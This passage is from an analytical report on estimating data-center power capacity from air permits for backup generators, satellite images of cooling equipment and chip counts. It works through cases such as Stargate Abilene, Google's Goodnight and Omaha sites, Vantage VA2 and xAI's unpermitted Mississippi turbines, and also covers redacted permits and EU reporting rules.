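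Loyd also gives the capacity for each year, which is rare for a state agency. It was 135 megawatts in 2012, 1,586 in 2018 and 5,254 in 2024. In 2025 it rose 12% to 5,881 megawatts, while the national capacity implied by Business Insider's estimates grew by half. Much of the recent growth must therefore be in other states, which fits the new clusters on Business Insider's map.

### Finding sites before they open

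Permits can also reveal data centers that companies haven't announced. Cleanview, a market-intelligence firm, used them to build a tracker of planned projects, as it explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Its staff went through hundreds of files, including Virginia's permit list, Texas's database of federal operating permits, and environmental reviews in California. In the Texas database, they found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center.

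A permit often led the staff to other sources. Once they knew who was developing a project, they searched the developer's website, where they might find 20 more projects. Investor presentations and securities filings often gave the exact capacity and schedule of each phase, so the firm didn't always have to estimate capacity from generators. Local news about zoning applications led them to other projects nearby. Three people spent most of a summer on the first version.

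Cleanview sells access to its tracker, and its account of the method ends with an offer of a free trial, so the company has a commercial interest in presenting the search as difficult and its coverage as thorough. The Texas example is easy to check because the permit files are public, but it is much harder for a customer to tell how many projects the tracker misses.

A tracker's count can also grow because its coverage improves. Construction Dive (2026), a trade publication, used Cleanview's data to report that the number of planned US projects rose by 203% between March 16 and August 24, 2026, and the number of operating ones by 124%. The March figures came from project data that Cleanview supplied, and the August figures came from its public website. Companies can't have more than doubled the number of working data centers in five months, when one developer quoted in the article was waiting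 40 to 60 weeks or more for electrical equipment. Most of the increase in operating sites probably came from Cleanview adding or reclassifying existing data centers.

The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), a research group at Rutgers University, also used backup generator permits to locate data centers for a study of how they affect electricity rates, and credited investigative journalism for the idea. For this purpose, finding a site matters more than knowing its exact load.

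### The load of a single site

Permit surveys are good for finding data centers, identifying their owners and showing where the industry is growing. They are much less reliable for estimating the load of any one site. For example, the reporters identified Apple as the owner of a data center in Mesa that was permitted to an obscure company, but their record of its generators contains two inconsistent totals.

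According to the record, which marksblogg reproduces in full, the site has 249,715 horsepower of generators. The reporters converted this directly to 186 megawatts and estimated an average load of 47 to 74 megawatts, which implies a peak of 93 to 149. The 186 megawatts is shaft power, so the electrical capacity is probably nearer 170. If the reporters did the same for every site whose permit gave only horsepower, the error would also raise the national total.

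The same record has a bigger problem. A reporter's note lists the engines individually, and they add up to 356,969 horsepower, 43% more than the total used in the estimate. The two totals would agree almost exactly if the site had 38 of the largest engines instead of the 57 in the note. Another field lists 51 Tier 2 engines, which fits the smaller total better. The record dates the site's first permit to 2020 and its latest to 2022, so it may combine figures from two versions of the permit.

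With the horsepower correction, the peak load could be as low as 85 megawatts using the smaller total, or as high as 195 megawatts using the larger one. Mistakes like this may largely cancel out in a survey of more than a thousand sites, but finding the Mesa site's load would require going back to the permit and counting the engines.

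## Large AI sites: permits compared with satellite images, chips and on-site power plants

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power of individual large AI data centers by combining permits with satellite images of cooling equipment and the number of chips in each building, which companies sometimes announce. Its data covers 96 AI data centers, with a combined peak IT load of 15.1 gigawatts and a peak facility load of 19.6 gigawatts.

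According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a permit application lists a site's engines and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources on a site's future, but plans change, so it uses satellite images to check what the operator has built. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), analysts first estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then look to permits and company statements for corroboration.

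### Estimating load from cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits its IT load. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling in an image, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, based on manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products, converts these into cooling capacity. Two formulas then give the load:

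peak IT load = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

peak facility load = peak IT load × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment also removes. A building with 120 megawatts of cooling and an assumed overhead of 1.2 would have a peak IT load of 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, so the building's peak facility load would be 120 or 140 megawatts, depending on the company.

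Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Errors have been smaller where Epoch AI could check. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and were 77 to 118% of the reference value where it had some other reference, such as an IT load calculated from chips.

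Those percentages probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned it using the same reference data. Epoch AI also found that an IT load estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which is a safer guide. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts.

A generator permit can give a more precise estimate than cooling equipment can if the data center resembles the five in California. The formula based on those filings puts peak IT load at 51 to 71% of generator capacity, or about 16% either side of the midpoint. But the formula works only if the generators can power the whole site, which an estimate from cooling equipment doesn't assume.

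Misidentifying the equipment can cause a far larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model can't be used on them and permits matter more.

### From chips to power and back

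If the number of chips is known, Epoch AI uses a different formula:

peak IT load = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the processors, memory and networking in its server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but rarely has a chip count.

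Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight buildings in Texas. Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the other IT equipment. Assuming a round figure of 1.2 kilowatts per chip, a building would need 50,000 × 1.2 × 1.74 kilowatts, or about 104 megawatts.

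The calculation can also be reversed to find how many chips a building could hold, by dividing its peak IT load by the power per chip and the same factor of 1.74. Epoch AI then expresses the chips' combined speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, an older chip used for comparison. It estimates 127,000 H100 equivalents for each Abilene building, about 2.5 per chip.

This last step depends heavily on which chips a building contains. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from who owns the site and when it opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the same peak IT load, 79 megawatts, for each building at the Nebraska site, but it lists 40,000 H100 equivalents for the first building, which opened in 2024, and 111,000 for the third, which opened in 2026. Even if a permit established the power of both buildings exactly, their computing capacity would still be uncertain by a factor of almost three.

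### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility load at Abilene, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. The highest estimate is 1.37 times the lowest, about the spread expected from the method's stated error.

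Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the peak IT load at 103 megawatts per building, which implies a peak PUE of 1.43. Crusoe had reported the same figure. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that its customer now had six of the eight buildings, representing 618 megawatts, or six times 103. This agreement provides limited support because Oracle and Crusoe work from the same building design, and the chip count also came from Crusoe. The cooling equipment is the best evidence that doesn't depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

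Eight buildings would have a peak IT load of 824 megawatts and a peak facility load of 1,176 megawatts. The campus has two substations, of 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt, and their combined capacity of 1,200 megawatts fits the facility estimate well.

The timing was harder to predict. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Abilene's facility load would pass 1 gigawatt in July 2026. That would take seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, but only six were ready in September. Epoch AI now estimates that the last two opened around November 1, 2026, based mainly on Building 3, which took about seven months to open from a similar stage of construction.

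### A permit that checks the images

Air permits can cover cooling towers as well as engines, because droplets from the towers leave fine particles in the air. This let Epoch AI test its cooling model directly at Google Omaha. Satellite images show one building there with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures.

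A permit document lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow can remove 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

This is good evidence that Epoch AI can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from overhead images, but much weaker evidence about the building's load. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by a cooling overhead of 1 to 1.2 would give a peak IT load of 175 to 210 megawatts, more than twice the 79 megawatts that Epoch AI now lists. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for hotter chips later on, and generator capacity can exceed load for much the same reasons.

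### Abilene's generators and its load

At Abilene, a researcher can compare the permitted generators with a load figure from other sources. Texas's standing rule covers the diesel generators there, but the site also needs a federal operating permit because its potential to emit exceeds 100 tons a year for several pollutants. The draft, TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit*, lists every engine. (TCEQ is the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's air regulator.)

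The draft lists 62 emergency diesel generators of 2 to 3 megawatts each, totaling 169.9 megawatts, and ten gas turbines. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), a file of permit correspondence and application papers, lists five of the turbines at 38 megawatts each and the other five at 34.1, for a total of 360.5 megawatts.

It isn't clear how many buildings this equipment was meant to serve. Epoch AI says the air permit application is for Buildings 1 and 2, but Meszaros, a consultant who prepared application papers for the developer, based the site description on its "full buildout". The table therefore gives the ratio for both cases, using 147 megawatts per building.

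| Buildings served | Peak facility load | Ratio, diesels only | Ratio, diesels and turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1 and 2 | 294 MW | 0.58 | 1.80 |
| All eight | 1,176 MW | 0.14 | 0.45 |

Neither diesel ratio is close to the 1.18 to 1.31 in the California filings. The gap doesn't depend on Epoch AI's choice of 147 megawatts, because the IT equipment in the first two buildings would need 206 megawatts at full load, more than all 62 diesels could supply. A researcher who divided the diesel capacity by California's average ratio of 1.23 would estimate a peak facility load of 138 megawatts for the whole campus, which is less than the load of one of its buildings.

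The number of generators is no better a guide to a site's size. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that 38 Texas data centers have received permission since 2024 for more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, an average of about 55 each. Abilene is one of the largest AI sites in the world, but its 62 generators are only slightly above that average.

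### Why backup can fall short of the load

Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak load, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. One possible reason is that some of their work can be interrupted. AI training software saves its progress at intervals, so in a power cut the operator loses the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* points out that training doesn't need the same uptime guarantees as inference (running finished models for users).

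That explains why an operator might accept partial backup, but it doesn't show that Crusoe did so for this reason. Goodnight, a campus that Crusoe is building in the Texas Panhandle, provides slightly better evidence. Latitude Media reports that state conditions would require the data center to cut its entire load within 30 minutes of notice. But the regulator imposed such conditions over developers' objections, so they may be better evidence of what a large load can be made to do than of what its operator would choose.

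Batteries could also replace some diesel generators, and air permits don't list them because they emit nothing. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports battery storage in Goodnight's amended county tax filings, and Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* estimates it at about 1 gigawatt. A battery of that power could carry a very large load for minutes or hours, depending on how many megawatt-hours it stores. The filings don't link the batteries to a smaller number of diesel generators.

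The evidence is strongest for on-site power plants. Crusoe told Floodlight that Abilene's ten turbines are only for backup. Their 360.5 megawatts would be 1.23 times the peak facility load of Buildings 1 and 2, the same as the average ratio in California. This is what one would expect if Crusoe had sized the turbines as ordinary backup for its first two buildings, though it may be a coincidence.

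The turbines and diesels together cover less than half of the eight buildings' peak load. Unless the campus has other backup that needs no air permit, a long grid failure would shut down much of it. Crusoe has applied for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* puts the additional turbines at 1,398 megawatts, which would bring the total to about 1,760 megawatts, or 1.5 times the eight buildings' peak load. Some of that capacity may be for future buildings.

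The air permit application lists each turbine's expected operation as 8,760 hours a year, or all the time, so the permit alone would not show that the turbines are for backup. Global Energy Monitor doesn't class them as backup. Floodlight's thermal images from late March 2026 showed one of the ten running, which fits Crusoe's account, but the images show only one moment. Cleanview thinks the turbines may have been the main supply at first and would become backup once the full grid connection was ready.

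The substations partly support that idea. Epoch AI estimates that Building 2 opened in December 2025, before the larger substation was finished. At full load, the two buildings would have needed 294 megawatts, but the smaller substation could supply only 200. Either the buildings were running well below full load or the turbines were supplying the rest.

Crusoe's plans could make it even harder to distinguish main power from backup power. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes a request to let five of the gas turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year each. With diesel stored on site, those turbines could keep running if the gas supply failed. They would then serve the same purpose as backup diesel generators, but the permit would list them as gas turbines.

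### Turbines beside diesels at Goodnight

On-site gas plants are still much more common in plans than in operation. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 59 data centers planning about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, most of it gas. Only about 2 gigawatts was running in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites around Memphis.

*The Power Behind AI*, by Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, lists 74 planned gas plants with a combined capacity of 143 gigawatts. It also reports that the emissions in these plants' permits overwhelmingly leave out the data centers' backup generators. A researcher may therefore need two permits to see all the equipment at one site, and could easily mistake either one for the complete record.

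Crusoe, which is developing the Goodnight campus with Google, applied to TCEQ in January 2026 for a permit covering both gas turbines and backup diesel generators. TCEQ's Spanish summary of application 182880, *Resumen en Lenguaje Sencillo del Permiso Inicial de Revisión de Nuevas Fuentes*, gives the proposed emissions but no power ratings. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026), which quotes the application, lists 20 gas turbines with a combined rating of 933 megawatts, 173 backup diesels totaling 519 megawatts, and ten more diesels for starting the turbines.

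The state's summary lists about 4.6 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions a year, which provides a check on the turbine figure. If 933 megawatts of turbines ran at full output all year, emissions would be about 1,124 pounds per megawatt-hour. Burning natural gas releases roughly 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units, so the turbines would be converting about 36% of the fuel's energy into electricity. That is very close to the efficiency of the turbines at Vantage's VA2, so the 933 megawatts is believable.

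The grid supplies Buildings 1 to 4, with the diesels as backup. Buildings 5 and 6 have no grid connection and depend entirely on the turbines, which also provide backup for Building 4. The 933 megawatts is therefore a ceiling on the sustained load of Buildings 5 and 6, but not of the other four.

For those four buildings, the diesels are the better guide to capacity. Crusoe's original plans for Goodnight used the Abilene building designs, and four such buildings would have a peak facility load of about 588 megawatts. The diesels total 519 megawatts, or 88% of that load, and the turbines behind Building 4 could make up the shortfall. Goodnight's grid-connected buildings therefore seem to have nearly full backup, which Abilene's diesels don't provide.

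Adding the turbine and diesel capacities would give 1,452 megawatts, 41% more than the roughly 1,030 megawatts Cleanview lists for the campus. The sum counts the backup for Building 4, and any spare turbines and diesels, as extra load. Dividing the diesel capacity alone by 1,030 megawatts would give 0.50, which would misleadingly suggest partial backup, since two of the six buildings were never meant to rely on the diesels.

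The 1,030 megawatts may be out of date. According to the application, Crusoe intends to run the turbines constantly at full load. If it does, Buildings 4 to 6 would use 933 megawatts together, and three more buildings of the Abilene design would bring the campus to nearly 1,400. But an applicant has good reason to assume constant full output, since a permit based on anything less could restrict how it runs the plant. New Project Media reports that the latest tax filings leave out details of the project, which could mean a redesign. Google told Cleanview that it had not signed an agreement to buy the gas plant's power.

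### The dispute over Vantage VA2

VA2, in Loudoun County, was the first data center in Virginia to run on its own power plant. Its gas turbines have been the main power supply since April 2024. Its 49 emergency diesel generators together have slightly more capacity than the turbines, so an operator with an on-site plant doesn't always install fewer diesels.

In February 2026, EmPower Analytics Group completed a study for the Piedmont Environmental Council on VA2's effects on public health. EmPower assumed that the site emitted the full annual amounts its permit allows. In April, Virginia DEQ responded that this assumption significantly overstated actual emissions, and published its own figures for 2025.

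| Pollutant | Permit limit, tons a year | Virginia DEQ's figure for 2025 | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 56.5 | 38.9 | 69% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 95.0 | 44.7 | 47% |
| Sulfur dioxide | 19.2 | 13.3 | 69% |
| Carbon monoxide | 41.8 | 20.3 | 49% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 42.9 | 12.1 | 28% |

Virginia DEQ says such gaps are typical of data centers because operators build substantial spare capacity. Its figures for actual emissions are partly estimates too. Tests of the turbines' exhaust in September 2024 measured nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds, but not fine particles. The agency estimated fine-particle emissions by multiplying the highest rate the permit allows by the hours the turbines ran.

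The turbines ran for a combined 47,768 hours in 2025, 68% of the possible total, which is why their fine-particle emissions came to 69% of the permit limit. Fine particles were the main subject of the health study, and for that pollutant the state had shown only that the turbines ran for fewer hours than they could have. By the state's own figures, using the permit limit overstated fine-particle emissions by about 45%, compared with more than 110% for nitrogen oxides. The agency also objected to the study's air-pollution models, but that objection doesn't affect how to read the permit.

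The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied two days later that the state had looked at compliance, while the study examined how the permitted emissions would affect people's health over time, because more developers are applying to build plants like this one. The permit limit is a reasonable figure for that purpose, since it is what the state has agreed to allow. But Virginia DEQ was right that it is the wrong figure for what VA2's neighbors breathed in 2025.

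VA2's eight turbines have a combined rating of 132 megawatts, but on average only about 5.5 of them were running. Even at full output, those would have supplied about 90 megawatts, so the site's average load in 2025 could not have been much higher.

The running hours also suggest a lower limit. Vantage's Virginia DEQ permit requires it to treat the exhaust when a turbine is at half load or more, except during startups, shutdowns and malfunctions, and the company reported only 637 hours without treatment. If the turbines were at half load or more for all the other hours, the average was at least 44 megawatts. The range of 44 to 90 megawatts is wide, but it describes the electricity the site actually used, which can't be determined from a list of engines.

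At the California ratios, the 135 megawatts of emergency diesel generators would back up a peak facility load of 103 to 114 megawatts, which is compatible with that average. Vantage could determine the actual load from its own records, because the permit requires it to record each turbine's load at least every fifteen minutes.

Those records will be most useful while VA2 still makes its own power. Vantage plans to shut the turbines down and connect to the grid as soon as Dominion upgrades its transmission lines. A utility would then meter the load, and the 49 diesels would again be the best public evidence of the site's size.

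## Missing, withheld and out-of-date records

Vantage's permit for VA2 is public, names the company and gives a rating for every engine. Many other permits are less useful. Some states let companies keep the ratings secret, some permits are in the name of an obscure subsidiary, and some list generators that nobody has installed. At least one very large AI site has run for months on turbines that had no air permit. Permit records can therefore understate a site's capacity, overstate it or omit the site entirely.

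### Ratings withheld as trade secrets

In Business Insider's 2025 survey, 10 states had fully or partly redacted the generator capacity in 19 permits, 12 of them Google's, as a trade secret. Capacity totals based on permits omit sites whose permits are fully redacted and undercount those whose permits are partly redacted.

Nineteen permits is a small share of a survey covering 1,240 data centers, but Google's sites can be very large. In May 2026, Google applied to install 349 megawatts of generators at a single Virginia campus. If Google's 12 redacted permits each omitted that much capacity, the survey would have missed about 4.2 gigawatts, or 6% of the 68 gigawatts implied by its estimates. The shortfall is probably smaller, since some of the permits omit only part of the capacity. A 6% error matters little for a national total, but the missing capacity could put Google far too low in a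 ranking of companies by permitted capacity.

Google asked Oregon's regulator to withhold its generator list and ratings as a trade secret, and the agency agreed. Amazon's lists were public, so Ehrlich could add up its generators but not those at Google's data centers in The Dalles. The same kind of information is available in Virginia, where Oil & Gas Watch, a news service run by an environmental nonprofit, obtained records of recent applications under the Freedom of Information Act. Its report gives the number and combined capacity of Google's generators.

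If the Oregon regulator's statewide total of 6,328 megawatts includes Google's generators, a researcher may be able to get around the state's redaction by subtracting the capacity listed in every other company's public permits from that total.

### Whether a rating is emission data

The Clean Air Act protects trade secrets but makes an exception for emission data, which must be public. EPA's *Special rules governing certain information obtained under the Clean Air Act* (2014) defines emission data in three parts:

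- information necessary to determine what a source has emitted, including the amount
- information necessary to determine what the source may legally emit, including, where needed, how and at what rate it operates
- a general description of the source, detailed enough to distinguish it from others

These rules govern EPA's own files, but states hold most data-center permits. However, most of the state, local and tribal agencies whose procedures EPA (2018) looked at used the federal rule as their basic reference, and most said that companies could not claim emission data as confidential.

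The definition doesn't mention generator ratings, so the dispute is over the word "necessary". A generator's potential emissions depend on its rating, which makes the rating look necessary. A company could reply that its permit already states the emission limits in pounds and tons, so the public can learn how much it may legally emit without knowing the rating.

That reply is weak in Oregon. According to Ehrlich, permits there limit the pollution from routine maintenance but don't state how much a site could emit during an outage. Nobody outside the agency can work that out without the ratings. The reply is stronger in Virginia, where permits typically limit each engine's hourly emissions and the whole site's annual emissions.

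EPA faced a similar question when it decided which reported greenhouse gas data would be confidential. Its rule (EPA, 2011) left out "inputs to emission equations", the numbers from which a company calculates its emissions. A generator's rating is that kind of number. The rule doesn't cover ordinary air permits, but the omission suggests that the answer wasn't obvious even to EPA, which wrote the definition.

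Under the Clean Air Act, the contents of the federal operating permits that major sources need can't be confidential, though applicants can submit trade secrets separately. Most data centers stay below the major-source threshold, so this rule doesn't apply to them.

Even if a state withholds the ratings, it should release the emission limits, which sometimes reveal an engine's size. Oil & Gas Watch reports that nitrogen oxides from 21 generators at Project Skye, a Google site planned for Chesterfield County, Virginia, could reach 53 pounds an hour. At 6 grams per horsepower-hour, the usual ceiling in Northern Virginia, a single engine of about 4,000 horsepower would emit that much and generate about 2.75 megawatts. The 53 pounds is therefore probably for one engine, perhaps because the operator would test them one at a time. The 21 generators would then total about 58 megawatts. Google's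 generators at its other new Virginia campus average 2.7 megawatts, which supports the estimate.

### Owners and tenants

An unfamiliar name on a permit doesn't affect a state's total capacity, but it makes the parent company's capacity look smaller than it is. Virginia DEQ's list of issued permits includes Nova Mango Farms LLC, Cashvad Ventures LLC and 22995 Wilder Court LLC. It also includes VADATA Inc, an Amazon subsidiary that a search for "Amazon" would miss.

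Company names in the list can sometimes help identify a permit's developer. One row names both STACK Infrastructure, a data-center developer, and SI NVA06A LLC. Three more rows have names that begin with "SI NVA" but don't mention STACK. They very likely belong to the same developer, in which case a search for "STACK" would find only one of the four permits.

Names also go out of date. A 2009 permit in Prince William County is listed under Oath, a name that Verizon's internet business used only from 2017 to 2019. The state must have updated the name at least once after issuing the permit, but not after the business stopped using Oath. To find the present owner, a researcher would do better to start from the permit's address, as JLARC's staff did when they matched permits to county property records.

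Shared buildings are harder to resolve, because the landlord usually holds the permit for generators that serve all the tenants. Equinix, which rents space to many customers, has nine rows on Virginia's list. A bank with servers in one of those buildings would not appear in the records, and Equinix's permit would include the generator capacity that serves the bank. If the bank declared 5 megawatts, the permit could show only that the building had enough generator capacity. The tenant's lease or its own electricity meter would be better evidence.

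### Early, lapsed and old permits

A recent permit can make a site look much larger than it is, because it may list generators that the operator has not yet installed. A Virginia DEQ approval becomes invalid if the operator misses the 18-month deadline for starting construction, stops work for 18 months or more, or fails to finish within a reasonable time.

Developers routinely build in phases, and a company that keeps building may be able to hold a valid permit for years while many of its generators remain uninstalled. It can also ask for an extension before the permit lapses if it can show that the original choice of pollution controls is still appropriate. This should be harder to show for uncontrolled diesel engines now that the state expects better controls.

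The public list gives each permit's date of issue but doesn't show whether the permit has lapsed, so a permit for an abandoned project looks the same as one for a working data center. The operator's installation notices would distinguish the two.

About 40 of the list's 195 rows date from more than ten years before its September 2026 update, and the oldest is from November 2000. Some are probably still accurate, because an operator that hasn't changed its generators has no reason to amend its permit. Others may list engines that the operator has removed, which would overstate the site's capacity. A permit would slightly understate capacity if the operator has since added generators small enough to be exempt.

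### The rush before Virginia's July 2026 deadline

In April 2026, Virginia passed a law requiring stronger pollution controls on new data-center generators, and Virginia DEQ revised its guidance the same month. For applications received on or after July 1, the agency presumes that each diesel engine will have equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and soot. Together, these controls make an engine roughly equivalent to Tier 4.

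Developers had less than three months to apply under the older, cheaper standards. Oil & Gas Watch counted 19 applications that spring, nearly two-thirds of them in the last two weeks of June. The applications covered a combined 2.8 gigawatts of generators, about a tenth of the capacity that the Sierra Club's count implies for the whole state.

Seven applications were for new campuses and accounted for nearly 1.8 gigawatts. The other 12 were for expansions, which ranged from one or two generators to 187 at Vantage's VA3 site.

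| Project | Filed in 2026 | Generators | Generator capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVAIO, Appomattox County | April 9 | 280 | 840 MW |
| Google, Botetourt County | May 13 | 129 | 349 MW |
| Google, Chesterfield County (one building) | June 30 | 21 | about 58 MW (estimated) |

These filing dates could be a very poor guide to when the sites will need power. A company that expected to need generators in 2028 had good reason to apply in June 2026. Some of the 19 applications would have come that spring anyway, because data centers were expanding quickly, but the bunching in the last two weeks is hard to explain without the deadline.

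The projects may still be real. AVAIO filed the day after the governor signed the law, which is too little time to design an 840-megawatt backup plant, so the law probably changed when AVAIO applied more than what it planned to build. The 18-month rule also discourages purely speculative applications, because a developer that doesn't start building in time could lose the benefit of the older standards.

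Google filed its application for Project Skye in Chesterfield County one day before the new rules took effect. The application covers only one building, although the site could eventually have four, so the deadline may have made the project look smaller. If each of the other three buildings needed as many generators, the campus would have about 230 megawatts of generator capacity, four times the amount in the application.

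The rush will also distort any count by year. In September 2026, Virginia's list of issued permits had no entries for Botetourt or Appomattox County. Amazon waited a little over four months for its IAD-180 permit, and the Botetourt application must also go through a public comment period. The approvals could therefore look like a burst of growth in late 2026 or 2027, after the deadline that helped cause it.

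### Sites with no permit on file

Size exemptions and general permits mostly hide small sites, except in states like Texas, where a standing rule can cover a large one.

The turbines that power xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, are a much bigger omission. They stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI is now part of SpaceX, but the property belongs to a subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC. The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 for running the turbines without an air permit.

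The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) tracks the turbines using aerial and satellite photographs and emails that xAI's consultants sent to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality. Later counts come from news reports and Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. Gizmodo reported that xAI added 19 turbines between March and May 2026. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) cites a higher count from court filings, and Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* gives the highest.

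| Date | Turbines without a permit | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3 | not given | NAACP |
| October 2025 | 18 | 400.5 MW | NAACP |
| January 2026 | 27 | at least 495 MW | NAACP |
| May 2026 | 46 | not given | Gizmodo |
| June 2026 | 57 | not given | Mississippi Today |
| Mid-2026 or later | 59 | not given | Earthjustice |

Fifty-nine turbines would total about 1.1 gigawatts if their average size matched that of the first 27. The estimate is rough because even the first two capacity figures seem to use different ratings. The consultants' total of 400.5 megawatts for 18 turbines would exactly match ratings of 16.5, 25 and 35 megawatts for the three models on site. The complaint lists the same models at 13, 22 to 25, and 25 megawatts, possibly because turbines produce less in hot weather. At the higher set of ratings, the 27 turbines would total 566 megawatts.

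The turbines' capacity also differs from the load. Thermal images from October 31, 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. In some ways, though, the emails are better evidence than a permit would have been, because they include the date each of the first 18 turbines arrived.

### The dispute over mobile turbines

xAI told the Mississippi regulator about its plans on July 25, 2025. Four days later the agency replied that the turbines would not need permits. As Stan reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), the agency considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI argues that it relied on this advice.

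The NAACP points to the federal standards for turbines, which treat a turbine as stationary unless it moves, or is meant to move, while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle to make it portable. Each of these turbines weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the complaint describes concrete pads beneath them. Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources but, according to the complaint, not temporary ones.

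The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major-source permit at a new site in that area. It wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtains permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

In June 2026 the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit, with support from a Pentagon declaration. In July, xAI argued that the NAACP was interfering with decisions that Congress had left to regulators, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). The argument has some force because xAI asked the state before installing anything, but a state agency's letter can't change what the federally approved rules require.

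Judge Debra M. Brown reached much the same conclusion. She rejected the Justice Department's request on October 19 and denied xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this position did not bind the court. She also found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan.

The October 30 ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law or owes any penalty. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the company has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case.

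The complaint says that xAI had already run turbines without permits in Memphis, for its first Colossus data center. In December 2025 a county board dismissed an appeal over the Memphis turbines as moot, according to an anonymous timeline, *Wiki/Primary documents*.

Southaven now has a permit on file, but it covers different turbines. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for MZX Tech in March 2026 and upheld that decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10. A search of the state's permits in February would not have shown the 27 turbines already on site. Adding the 41 permitted turbines to the 59 that Earthjustice counted could now result in an overcount, because the permanent turbines may replace many of the temporary ones.

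## Using permits to test what operators declare

An official can check an operator's declaration against a permit only if both describe the same quantity, and often they don't. Some governments ask operators to declare the power of their installed servers, while others ask for a year's electricity use. Published descriptions of the main reporting schemes don't mention using air permits as a check.

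### What operators have to report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each site's owner, location, floor area and annual energy use. They must also state the redundancy of the site's electrical systems, such as N+1 or 2N, and meter the energy from backup generators separately, but they don't have to list the generators or their ratings.

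The main power figure operators declare is the combined nominal demand of the installed IT equipment. An operator that can't determine it may instead give the rated IT load, which is the most the building's power and cooling systems can support. In a half-full building designed for 60 megawatts of servers, the installed demand would be about 30 megawatts and the rated load 60. A generator permit is a fair test only of the rated load, because operators size backup generators for a full building.

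Knowing the redundancy level could make that test more precise. An official who knew that a site had fully duplicated generators could divide their capacity by 2 instead of guessing. "N+1" is less helpful because the official still wouldn't know how many generators share each spare.

Only the European Commission and national governments can see a site's figures, and the public gets totals by country. An outside researcher may therefore have the permit but not the declaration. Draft amendments (European Commission, 2026) would replace the municipal location code with one for a larger region, so officials would have to match sites mainly by name and owner.

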